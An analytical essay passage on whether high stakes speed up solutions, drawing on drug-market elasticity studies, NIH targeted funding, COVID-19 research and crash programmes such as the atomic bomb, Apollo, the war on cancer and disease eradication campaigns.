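Agarwal and Gaule (2021), in *What Drives Innovation*, estimated the world market for each of 75 kinds of disease by counting the deaths it caused in each country and weighting them by national income. They then compared the market with the number of new clinical trials. The elasticity was about one half, so a disease with four times the market had only about twice as many trials, a pattern they call the law of diminishing effort.

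By this estimate, a tenfold larger market brings about three times as many trials, close to the NIH's response to a tenfold larger burden. In the running example of a problem that might take anywhere from 100 to 100 million researcher-years, tripling the effort raises the chance of success from 33 to 41 per cent, while ten times the effort would raise it to 50 per cent.

Demand from paying patients can draw drug companies to a disease, as it did with gout. As Americans grew older and heavier, more of them developed this painful joint disease, and in 2009 regulators approved the first new gout drug in more than 40 years. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) recount in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that Ardea Biosciences discovered by accident that an AIDS drug it was developing might work against gout. The company switched to gout, hoping to sell $1 billion of the drug a year,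 when sales of all gout medicines came to $53 million.

Patients who cannot pay attract much less of this effort. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found that drug development was related to the burden of disease in richer countries but not in poor ones (cited in Dubois, 2025, *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective*). In the 1990s the Global Forum for Health Research claimed that only 10 per cent of the world's health research money went to diseases responsible for 90 per cent of the burden. Researchers have questioned the exact figures, but they agree that many diseases of poor countries get too little attention.

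Effort also falls short when everybody shares the benefit. Once scientists know how to treat a disease, every country can use the knowledge, even if its government paid nothing towards it, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Dubois reports that when the US government increases its funding for research on a disease by 10 per cent, other governments cut theirs by 2 to 3 per cent. The NIH provides about half of the world's public money for medical research. If it provides half of the money for a particular disease, a 10 per cent increase would raise the world total by 3.5 to 4 per cent after those cuts, compared with 5 per cent without them.

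Antibiotics have a similar problem, because stopping a resistant infection also protects people who never buy the drug. In 2012 the United States tried to compensate by giving the makers of certain new antibiotics five extra years without competition. This reward attracted effort to the easier part of the problem. According to Dubois, a study of the policy found that it made trials more successful only for projects that used known technologies, and that it produced few truly new antibiotics.

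A problem's great importance may even weaken the financial reward for solving it. If a drug would help hundreds of millions of people, governments will come under pressure to keep its price down. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson promised not to profit from their vaccines while the emergency lasted. Companies can foresee this pressure, and Agarwal and Gaule suggest it as one reason why effort rises more slowly than market size. Other reasons they suggest are a shortage of ideas or skilled people, and managers' reluctance to take large risks.

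### What it costs to make scientists change subject

Funders who want to respond to a need also have to find scientists to do the work, and most already have a subject. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied NIH competitions that set aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared each scientist's earlier work with the competition's topic and looked at who applied.

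In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in funding to take on a project that differed by 30 per cent from their earlier work. None of the NIH's common grant types is that large. A competition's topic mattered much more than its money in whether scientists applied. Those whose work was among the closest 1 per cent to the topic were far more likely to apply than everyone else. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), from the American Economic Association, reports that being this close had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

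Myers also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but went unfunded because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four or five years, so a single grant did not permanently move scientists to the new topic.

The scientist spends the $4 million on research, so the money isn't simply lost. The final version of the study, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), found that targeted competitions seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But the figure means that a modest increase in funding will mostly pay people who were already working on something similar.

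Scientists who move far from their previous research tend to produce less influential work. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found this in every field they examined and at every career stage, and the penalty has grown over time. Counting the researchers who join an important problem therefore overstates how much useful effort it has gained, even if they don't duplicate each other's work.

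### The exception of COVID-19

Scientists changed subject quickly when COVID-19 appeared. Schmallenbach and colleagues report that respiratory infections and tuberculosis accounted for 3 per cent of disease research in 2019 and 12 to 14 per cent in 2020 and 2021. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study of scientists' moves, found that researchers in all fields moved far from their earlier subjects to study the virus, though the penalty for moving applied to them too.

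Agarwal and Gaule estimated that COVID-19 had 7 to 20 times as many clinical trials as expected from its market, and later widened the range to between 4 and 26. In the first months of the pandemic, up to half of all new trials were about COVID-19. Researchers started 38 per cent more trials in total in 2020 than in 2019, while trials for other diseases fell by less than 2 per cent, according to Agarwal and Gaule's summary, *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation*.

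Much of this effort did not depend on sales. Public institutions such as universities and hospitals ran 70 per cent of the COVID-19 trials, compared with about 60 per cent of all trials in 2019. One publicly funded British trial had recruited more than 11,500 patients by June 2020 and showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid with little prospect of large profits, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by up to a third. Governments also paid for research and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

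COVID-19 therefore shows that very high stakes can attract far more effort than the market alone would. But the danger was immediate and visible, and it threatened the countries that had the money and laboratories to respond. Tuberculosis and depression do enormous harm every year without prompting a similar effort. The number of trials is also a poor measure of what they achieved, since hospitals that start trials in a hurry may test the same drug as one another or recruit too few patients to learn anything.

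### How many more drugs does a larger market bring?

It is hard to measure what this effort produces, because cause runs both ways. Diseases with large markets get more new drugs, but a good drug also creates a market when people start paying for a treatment that didn't exist before. To find out whether larger markets lead to more drugs, economists need cases where the size of a market changed for a reason unrelated to research. Three well-known studies each found such a case, but their results differ by more than a factor of ten.

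Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population to measure how market size affects the number of new drugs. Older people buy more heart drugs, for example, so that market grows as their numbers do. They held fixed how much people of each age spent on each category of drug, and calculated how population changes alone would have altered each market between 1970 and 2000. When the potential market grew by 1 per cent, the number of new drugs that regulators approved rose by 4 to 6 per cent. The count included generics, which are copies of existing drugs, and approvals of generics rose more than approvals of original drugs.

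Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood studied how drug development responded to Medicare Part D, which Congress passed in 2003 to subsidise prescription drugs for older and disabled Americans. The law greatly enlarged the market for drugs that older people use, such as those for Alzheimer's disease, but not for contraceptives. In the drug classes that gained most, the number of drugs entering the first phase of human trials rose, compared with earlier trends, by 26 per cent in 2004–2005 and by 51 per cent in 2008–2010. Blume-Kohout and Sood estimated that the elasticity of new drug launches with respect to market size was 2.8.

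Dubois and colleagues counted only drugs based on new molecules, and compared them with worldwide revenue instead of American revenue alone. They used sales data for 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, and isolated the changes in revenue that came from national income and from the number of people dying of each kind of disease. They found an elasticity of 0.23. At that rate, it takes about $2.5 billion of additional revenue to bring one new molecule to market. In his 2025 review, Dubois describes a re-estimate with newer data that gave 0.30.

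*The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to reconcile these results. It restates each one as a response to actual revenue in the United States, where drug companies make most of their profits.

| Study | Why the market changed | Reported elasticity | Restated for US revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing of the US population | 4 to 6 | 1 to 1.5 |
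| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare Part D | 2.8 | 2.8 (short run) |
| Dubois and colleagues | Deaths and incomes in 14 countries | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.58 |

The largest correction is for the difference between potential market and actual sales. A 1 per cent rise in Acemoglu and Linn's potential market went with a 4 per cent rise in actual sales. Dividing their estimate by four gives 1 to 1.5, which is still well above the figure from Dubois and colleagues but no longer 20 times as high.

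The Medicare estimate may be so high because Blume-Kohout and Sood could observe only the first few years after the law changed. When a market grows, companies rush to start new projects, and the added competition then makes further projects less profitable. Filson modelled this in an earlier paper by supposing that every country abandoned its limits on drug prices. In his model, the number of research programmes almost tripled at first, then settled at about 50 per cent above its original level, so the initial increase was almost four times the lasting one.

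The estimate from Dubois and colleagues may be too low for the United States. Companies earn higher margins there, so an extra dollar of American sales should encourage more research than one elsewhere. If sales outside the United States had no effect, the American elasticity would be 0.58. Dubois and colleagues also had to fill in many years of missing sales figures, and errors in the filled-in figures could have pulled the estimate towards zero.

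Filson and colleagues conclude that the typical long-run elasticity is between 0.25 and 1.5, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in expected revenue would eventually lead companies to produce between 2.5 and 15 per cent more new drugs. The range depends partly on the reviewers' judgement, since they had to decide which estimates to adjust and by how much. But every credible study they reviewed found a positive effect, so larger rewards do produce more drugs.

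An elasticity is of little use when there is no existing market. In 1991 US health officials recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and within a decade the share of infants vaccinated rose from almost none to 90 per cent. New vaccine trials increased from 1.25 a year in the mid-1980s to 3.25 in the late 1990s. Because the market grew by an infinite percentage, the formula gives an elasticity of zero, although trials more than doubled. The published elasticities come mostly from diseases for which companies were already selling drugs, so they are a poor guide to a problem that nobody has begun to solve.

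### Demand and scientific opportunity

The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in 1966 that inventors mostly go where the profits are. Other historians of technology give more weight to the progress of science, which makes some inventions possible long before others. Acemoglu and Linn's model has room for both. In its simplest form, the number of new drugs a year in a category is

*n* = *δπ* − *r*,

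where *π* is the yearly profit from selling the best drug in the category, *δ* is the number of new drugs that a unit of research spending produces, and *r* is the interest rate. A larger market raises *π*, while *δ* depends on the science. If *δπ* is less than *r*, research does not pay and companies do none.

Suppose that the best drug in a category earns $1 billion a year, that a new drug costs $10 billion of research on average, and that the interest rate is 3 per cent. Then *n*, the number of new drugs per year, is 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.07, or one about every 14 years. If the market doubles, *n* rises to 0.17, or one about every six years. But if the science is ten times harder, so that each new drug costs $100 billion of research, companies will do no research even if the market doubles, because *δπ* rises only from 0.01 to 0.02, which is still below the interest rate of 0.03.

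Drug projects differ greatly in their chances of success. Dubois (2025) calculates that about 14 of every 100 drugs for blood disorders that enter the first phase of human trials reach the market, compared with only 5 of every 100 for disorders of the nervous system. Nervous system disorders include dementia and depression, which are among the most burdensome diseases, but that burden has not made the brain easier to treat.

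Growing demand can also lower the average return on research. Kyle Myers and Mark Pauly argued this in a 2019 paper, using an idea from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. When people want more grain, farmers have to plant poorer land, and the average harvest per acre falls. Similarly, when people want more drugs, companies pursue ideas they would once have rejected. Myers and Pauly found that growing demand explained much of the growth in pharmaceutical research spending, and that the extra spending brought diminishing returns.

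This may be one reason drugs have become more expensive to develop. Dubois cites estimates that the expected cost of developing a new drug, including failures, rose from $230 million in the 1980s to $1.4 billion in 2013. The increase may partly reflect companies' greater willingness to pay for harder projects, though many people take it as a sign that science is getting harder. Falling returns would also help to explain the low elasticity that Dubois and colleagues found, but so would competition, which reduces the profit on each drug as more companies enter a market.

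In a 2011 study of medical publications, Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen tried to separate two causes of research, the benefit to patients and the quality of the research opportunities. They compared changes in how common each disease was with changes in what scientists wrote about, and used the text of the papers to estimate how good the opportunities were. The distinction matters because a new laboratory technique can attract researchers to a disease and also make it easier to treat. If the disease is important, people may wrongly attribute both effects to its importance.

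### From more drugs to one particular cure

How much we should expect from higher stakes depends heavily on which estimate of the elasticity is right. Suppose companies would introduce ten new drugs in some category over the next decade at the current market size. If the market doubles, an elasticity of *e* multiplies that number by 2^*e*. Companies would then introduce 11.7 drugs with an elasticity of 0.23 and about 70 with an elasticity of 2.8.

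To turn this into a chance of success, suppose one disease in the category has no treatment, and companies would produce an average of 0.1 treatments for it in the decade. If treatments arrive at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. The table shows what happens if doubling the market has the same proportional effect on this disease as on the whole category.

| Elasticity | New drugs in the category | Chance of a treatment for the disease |
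|---|---|---|
| Market unchanged | 10 | 10% |
| 0.23 | 11.7 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 28 | 25% |
| 2.8 | 70 | 50% |

Within the range that Filson and colleagues consider typical, doubling the market might barely change the chance of a treatment arriving within the decade, or might more than double it. Even at the top of that range, a treatment would be unlikely to arrive in that time.

The calculation assumes that the disease responds like the rest of its category, and none of these studies tested that. They counted drugs for many diseases at once. Ten new heart drugs may all lower blood pressure and do nothing for a rarer heart disease that doctors cannot treat. Companies have good reason to choose the easier targets, so the untreated disease probably gains less than the average. Regulators can also approve a drug that helps patients only a little and cures no one. And economists chose these categories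 because they had useful data on them. None of them started with a list of important unsolved diseases, set a date for each and counted how many were cured by then.

Research money can also produce results in areas the funder did not target. According to Dubois, the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that an additional $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.3 more patents on average, but that number alone does not show how many of the patents concern the disease the NIH meant to study. Viagra came from research on high blood pressure and angina, after doctors noticed an unexpected side effect in a clinical trial. In a count of new drugs, Viagra is a success for that research, although it went on sale for a different condition.

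## Crash programmes that met their deadlines and those that did not

Crash programmes are better evidence of how often people solve a specific problem by a date set in advance, which studies of drug markets cannot show. A crash programme is a large, well-funded effort to reach a stated technical goal by a stated date, and governments usually start one because they think the goal is vital. Politicians who want another tend to point to the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. President Richard Nixon did so in January 1971, when he asked Congress for money to find a cure for cancer, and again in 1973, when he promised that the United States would be able to do without foreign energy by 1980. OpenAI's 2023 goal of working out how to align superintelligence within four years has the same form.

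The table gives eight goals that people declared vital and dated. Amounts are in the dollars of the time.

| Goal | Promise | Money | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1941: bombs in three or four years | $2.2 billion | First test in July 1945 |
| Moon landing | 1961: a landing before 1970 | $19.4 billion | Landing in July 1969 |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 2020: hundreds of millions of doses by the end of the year | About $20 billion from the main US funder | Two vaccines in use in the US by December 2020, most doses in 2021 |
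| Cancer | 1970: conquest by 1976 | About $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | US death rate down by about a third since 1991, but still over 600,000 deaths a year |
| Cancer, second goal | 2003: no more suffering or death from cancer by 2015 | About $5 billion a year | About 596,000 US deaths in 2015 |
| AIDS vaccine | 1984: a vaccine ready for testing in about two years | Roughly $800 million a year worldwide in the 2010s | No vaccine |
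| Alzheimer's disease | 2012: prevention and effective treatment by 2025 | US research funding up from about $0.5 billion to over $3.5 billion a year | Drugs that modestly slow decline, no proven prevention |
| Fusion power | 1980: a demonstration plant by about 2000 | $20 billion planned over 20 years, much less provided | No plant sells electricity |

Total funding alone does not explain which programmes succeeded. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the bomb and Apollo with the energy research that followed the oil crisis of 1973. In 2008 dollars, the energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, nearly as much as the bomb ($22 billion) and Apollo ($98 billion) together, yet most people consider it less successful than either. At its peak, however, it took only 0.1 per cent of national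 income, compared with 0.4 per cent for each of the others. The bomb and Apollo programmes also each had a single goal and a single customer, the government. Energy researchers were looking for sources that would be diverse, clean and cheap enough for private buyers, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

### What people knew at the start

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Physicists soon learned that each split releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. An atomic bomb makes this chain reaction run fast enough to explode, so its principle was known before any government had a bomb project. In November 1941, a month before the United States entered the war, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) judged that a bomb would work if enough uranium-235 came together quickly, and called this "as sure as any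 untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The committee expected bombs within three or four years if the country made every possible effort, and the first test came three years and eight months later.

The other estimates were much worse. The committee thought that a plant to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, and everything else about $30 million. It could say only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The year before, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain had put the minimum at about 600 grams. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the British committee that took up their work thought a bomb could be ready in about two years, which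 would have meant 1943. Physicists knew from the principle that a bomb was possible, but not how much work it would take.

The Manhattan Project's main deadline was to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test and had never come close to building a bomb, so a much slower project would also have met that deadline.

Apollo began with a search for a goal that the United States could reach first. On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President John F. Kennedy asked for a survey of the options. In his memo, reproduced in Letters of Note's *Is there a space program which we could win?* (2010), he listed a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon and a Moon landing, and asked whether any other programme promised dramatic results "in which we could win". NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, replied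 in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* that the United States had no chance of being first to put up a laboratory with several people aboard, because the Soviet Union already had the rockets for it. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun (1961) saw "an excellent chance" of being first to land on the Moon. A landing needed rockets about ten times as powerful as the Soviet ones, so neither side had a head start. Von Braun thought an all-out programme could achieve a landing in 1967 or 1968.

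Kennedy chose the Moon partly because his advisers thought the country could get there. That makes Apollo weak evidence about goals that people choose only for their importance, such as curing a disease. But Apollo shows how far effort can bring a date forward. In December 1960 a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers reported that nobody could land on the Moon until after 1975. Eisenhower did not care whether anyone ever landed there, and the panel had no reason to assume a budget like Apollo's.

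The COVID-19 vaccines also depended on earlier work. Coronaviruses enter cells using a protein called the spike, which researchers had studied in the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and a vaccine works best if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. By 2017 researchers had learned to hold the MERS spike in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids. Others had spent decades on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA to provoke less of an immune reaction, and in 2018 US regulators approved the first drug that used tiny fatty particles to carry RNA into cells, though it was a different kind of RNA. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Moderna and the NIH settled on a vaccine design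 within days. The first volunteer received it on 16 March.

The vaccines also had a clear test. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 43,000 volunteers either their vaccine or a placebo and waited to see who fell ill. Of the first 170 cases, 162 were in the placebo group.

Few people expected a COVID-19 vaccine so soon. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, quote an April 2020 New York Times editorial that said a vaccine would probably not arrive "any time soon", since the fastest one yet developed had taken four years. They think earlier investment in the underlying technologies was crucial. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, still missed part of its goal. It aimed to deliver hundreds of millions of doses by the end of 2020, but only about three million Americans had received one by then.

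### The goals that slipped

The campaign for a war on cancer came close to saying outright that cancer could be cured soon because curing it was so important. In December 1969 campaigners bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Nixon that he could cure cancer. It quoted the cancer specialist Sidney Farber, who thought a cure was very close and the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into reaching the Moon.

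In 1971 nobody knew what turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one. Many researchers suspected viruses, and the National Cancer Institute spent a good deal of money looking for them, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers. Scientists identified the first mutated human gene that drives a cancer in 1982, six years after Congress had hoped to see the disease conquered. Cancer also proved to be hundreds of diseases, so there was no single cure. Treatment has improved greatly for some of them, including childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer, and deaths have also fallen because fewer people smoke and doctors find some tumours earlier. In 2003 the institute's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. Biologists understood the disease far better by then, but they still had no method they could expect to work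 on most advanced tumours.

The 1984 forecast of an AIDS vaccine was more modest than people tend to remember. Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, had just announced that scientists had found the virus, and she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial began in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped, but testing did not lead to a working vaccine. Most vaccines imitate an infection that many people recover from, but people almost never clear HIV without treatment. The virus mutates quickly, shields its surface with sugars and copies itself into the DNA of the cells it infects. In 1997 President Bill Clinton set a new goal of a vaccine within ten years. The best result so far came from a Thai trial in 2009, in which a vaccine reduced infections by about 31 per cent. Several later trials found no protection.

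Drugs have met much of the need for an HIV vaccine. Drug combinations have kept people with HIV alive since the mid-1990s. In 2012 US regulators approved Truvada, a daily pill, for preventing infection, and in 2025 they approved lenacapavir, an injection that protects people for six months. In one trial, none of the 2,134 young women who received the injection caught the virus. A forecaster who predicted in 1984 that scientists would find a vaccine in the 1990s was wrong, and one who predicted a preventive drug by then was more than ten years too early.

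The prospects for treating Alzheimer's disease looked poor when the US government published its plan in 2012. Researchers disagreed about the cause, and regulators had approved only one of the 244 compounds tested in trials over the previous decade. The plan helped to attract a great deal of money. Two newer drugs remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. One of them, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27 per cent over 18 months in its main trial. The plan set no threshold for "effectively" treating the disease, so people can disagree about whether this result meets the goal.

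Of the programmes that missed their deadlines, fusion power is the hardest to explain by a lack of knowledge. Fusion powers the Sun, and the hydrogen bomb test of 1952 showed that people could produce it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. The difficulty is holding a gas at over 100 million degrees for long enough to get more energy out than goes in. In 2022 an American laboratory used lasers to get 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, a large international reactor in France, was meant to start in 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research there in 2034.

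Many fusion researchers blame the missed deadline on a lack of funding. The 1980 law that set the goal envisaged spending $20 billion over 20 years, but oil prices fell and Congress lost interest. The country never really had a crash programme, so we can't tell from the missed deadline what one could have achieved. The episode does show that people can stop seeing a problem as important long before anyone solves it. ITER, however, has been delayed despite a budget of many billions.

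### Nelson's question and three rules for technological fixes

After Apollo, people often asked why a country that could land someone on the Moon could not fix its poorest city neighbourhoods. The economist Richard Nelson took up the question in his 1977 book, *The Moon and the Ghetto*. He argued that part of the answer is political, since people who agree on the need may want different solutions, but also that for some problems the know-how does not exist. Engineers knew in outline how to reach the Moon, but nobody had a reliable way to teach every child to read. Nelson returned to the subject in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011). By then, medicine had made great advances against many diseases, but methods of educating children had improved little.

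In Nature in 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson turned this contrast into three rules for judging when research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. ASU News summarises them in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

1. The technology must largely contain the link between cause and effect. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, but a reading lesson depends on the teacher, the child and the school.
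2. People must be able to judge the results by clear and fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccination has had one for more than two centuries, and researchers have been improving it ever since.

Sarewitz advised that when a problem fails these tests, funders should describe the research as exploration, with success "possible only over the long term and with a significant chance of failure". He and Nelson had social problems in mind, so applying the rules to bombs and reactors goes beyond their intended use. The scores below are also judgements, which are easier to make once the result is known.

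| Goal | Cause and effect in the technology | Clear test | Existing core | Met the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moon landing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Cancer (both goals) | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| AIDS vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes, or so it seemed | No |
| Alzheimer's disease | No | Partly | No | No |
| Fusion power | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

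The rules fit cancer and Alzheimer's disease well, because researchers did not know what to change in the body and the goals were vague. They fit the atomic bomb less well, because there was no earlier bomb to improve. The first controlled nuclear chain reaction took place in December 1942, in an experimental reactor that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one weapon. A strong theory seems to have made up for the lack of an earlier bomb, since physicists could calculate what would happen before they could build one.

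The AIDS vaccine fits the three rules worst. Sarewitz and Nelson themselves use vaccines as an example of a technology that passes all three, so an official applying the rules in 1984 would have had good reason to be optimistic. We can defend the third rule by saying that vaccination had no technical core for a virus that people do not recover from. That is probably correct, but scientists learned how much recovery mattered largely by failing to make a vaccine. The rule cannot help us forecast if we can tell whether a core exists only after seeing whether the research works.

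The first two rules seem closer to necessary conditions than to sufficient ones. None of the goals that didn't meet them succeeded on time, but the AIDS vaccine and fusion met both and still failed. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose using the rules to screen technologies as one step in a wider process of choosing between them, which is a less demanding use than forecasting.

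### What urgency can speed up

Crash programmes can do more than finish solving a problem that was nearly solved already. In 1941 an atomic bomb was possible in theory, but it was not certain that anyone would build one in the 1940s, and without a pandemic, coronavirus research could have stayed in laboratories for years. Gross and Sampat, who study how governments organise research in a crisis, describe several ways in which urgency saves time.

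Officials can cut paperwork so that work starts sooner. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) let contractors start work weeks or months before signing a contract. Officials can also pay for several methods at once. In 1942 nobody knew which of five ways of making bomb fuel would work, so the government planned pilot plants for all of them. Two had failed by the following spring, but backing all five had made it much more likely that at least one would work.

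A third way to save time is to overlap steps that people normally take in order. A company usually builds a factory for a new vaccine only after trials show that the vaccine works. If each stage takes two years, starting both together cuts the total from four years to two, but the factory is wasted if the trial fails. Warp Speed took this risk by paying for factories and doses before the trials had finished. A larger budget saves this time only if the funder is willing to risk wasting some of it. Steps that depend on earlier results must still wait for them, since nobody could have designed the COVID-19 vaccine, for example, before seeing the virus's genetic sequence.

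High stakes can also keep a project funded when its costs run far over the estimate. The Congressional Research Service puts the original estimate for the bomb at about $148 million, and the final cost was 15 times as much. Many civilian projects would be cancelled after such an overrun. But in February 1944 leaders in Congress effectively promised the War Department unlimited money, although they knew almost nothing about the work. In the running example, where difficulty lies between 100 and 100 million researcher-years, a funder who supports 15 times as much effort raises the chance of success by about 20 percentage points.

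During the Second World War, the medical committee of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) backed two ways of producing penicillin. One was to grow the mould that makes it naturally in bulk, and the other was chemical synthesis, which the committee thought more promising. By 1944 companies were growing enough mould to supply the armed forces, but chemists did not find a practical synthesis before the war ended. The two efforts had the same stakes, deadline and sponsor, so importance cannot explain why only one succeeded.

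After Japan cut off the supply of quinine, the malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds to find a substitute. Its best discovery, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, an existing drug that researchers showed was safe and effective. As with penicillin, the programme met the need in time with a drug that already existed in some form.

*The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) finds that the US medical research programme was worth more than its wartime results suggest. The programme cost about $21 million, roughly what the United States spent on four hours of fighting. After the war, research grew much faster on the medical subjects it had funded than on those it had not, especially if scientists had barely studied them before. Decades later, publications were still about 60 per cent higher in new subjects and just under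 20 per cent higher in established ones, according to the NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*. Drug categories that the programme had worked on also produced more new medicines in the 1950s and 1960s. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), which covers all of OSRD's inventions, finds that the funding helped to create clusters of technology companies and jobs, with effects lasting until at least the 1970s.

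The committee did not choose its subjects at random, and some of them, such as antibiotics, might have grown anyway. But the pattern across science, drugs and industry makes it likely that the funding caused part of the growth. This is good evidence that urgent research eventually produces benefits, but much weaker evidence that a particular result will arrive in time, because many of these gains, including chloroquine's success as a malaria drug, came after the war that the research was meant to help win.

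Urgency can also waste effort. Gross and Sampat note that many COVID-19 trials tested the same drug, hydroxychloroquine, while nobody coordinated research on questions such as mask design or when to reopen schools.

### A record that leaves out failures

People remember successes more readily than failures, and the claim that "we have always solved the problems that mattered" relies on those memories. Most accounts of wartime medicine feature penicillin, but few mention the failed attempt to synthesise it, though the same committee ran both efforts. Successes leave reminders such as a drug, a photograph of an astronaut or a national holiday, but hardly anyone marks the date of a missed deadline.

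People also replace failed goals with new ones. After the 1976 and 2015 deadlines had passed, cancer remained a national mission. President Barack Obama's administration launched a "moonshot" in 2016 to make ten years of progress in five, and in 2022 President Joe Biden set the goal of halving the death rate within 25 years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* notes how much the Obama initiative resembled Nixon's. The 2022 goal is better in that anybody will be able to check it, but a historian who looks only at the current goal will find one whose deadline has not passed. In 2024 Congress extended the law behind the Alzheimer's plan to 2035. Someone who forgets Nixon's 1980 deadline for energy independence can count that goal as a success. The United States missed the deadline by decades, then became a net energy exporter in 2019, largely because companies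 had learned to extract oil and gas from shale.

We cannot calculate a success rate from the eight goals in the first table either, because writers keep citing them because of how they turned out. A fairer sample would include every goal of a certain kind, regardless of outcome. Attempts to eradicate diseases come close to such a sample. Since the 1950s, the World Health Organization and its member states have tried to eradicate five human diseases worldwide.

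- **Smallpox:** an intensified campaign began in 1967 with a target of ten years. The last natural case was in October 1977.
- **Malaria:** the campaign began in 1955, and the organisation gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969.
- **Yaws:** mass treatment in the 1950s and 1960s nearly succeeded, but the disease came back. A later target of 2020 also passed.
- **Guinea worm:** the target was 1995. Only a handful of people now catch it each year, but it is not gone.
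- **Polio:** the target was 2000. The virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

One of the five campaigns succeeded, about ten months late. Five campaigns are too few to give a precise success rate, and eradication is an unusually strict goal, since a campaign that prevents 99 per cent of cases still fails. The campaigns have also spared millions of people from death or disability. But this record is very different from the one people have in mind when they say that humanity always manages in the end. Polio is also a reason for caution about the three rules, because it had a cheap, effective vaccine and a clear test from the beginning, yet war, distrust and the difficulty of reaching every child have kept it going.

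A problem that killed everyone could not appear in any historical record, because nobody would be left to write it down. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes when they judge it by how often these have happened in the past. Imagine 100 planets with intelligent life, each with a 50 per cent chance of suffering a certain catastrophe, which kills everyone nine times out of ten. On average, 50 planets escape it, five suffer it and survive, and 45 lose everyone. Only five of the 55 surviving planets, or 9 per cent, have the catastrophe in their past. A historian who took 9 per cent as the chance of the catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

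In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that this biases our estimates in the way that survivorship bias does. There is good reason to take this seriously, because survival is itself evidence. If 50 of the planets in the example were instead safe and the other 50 were certain to suffer the catastrophe, the same 55 planets would survive, but 50 of them would be safe. The inhabitants of the surviving planets would then be right to think that they probably live on a safe one. Whether a clean record should reassure us therefore depends on whether planets differ in how dangerous they are, or all face the same danger and some have been lucky.

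Even if our survival shows that the old dangers were small, it does not show that people are good at solving problems. Humans lived with the risk of asteroid impacts for about 300,000 years without knowing about it. They survived because large impacts are rare. No one tested a way to deflect an asteroid until 2022.

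## Famous mathematical problems before and after capable AI

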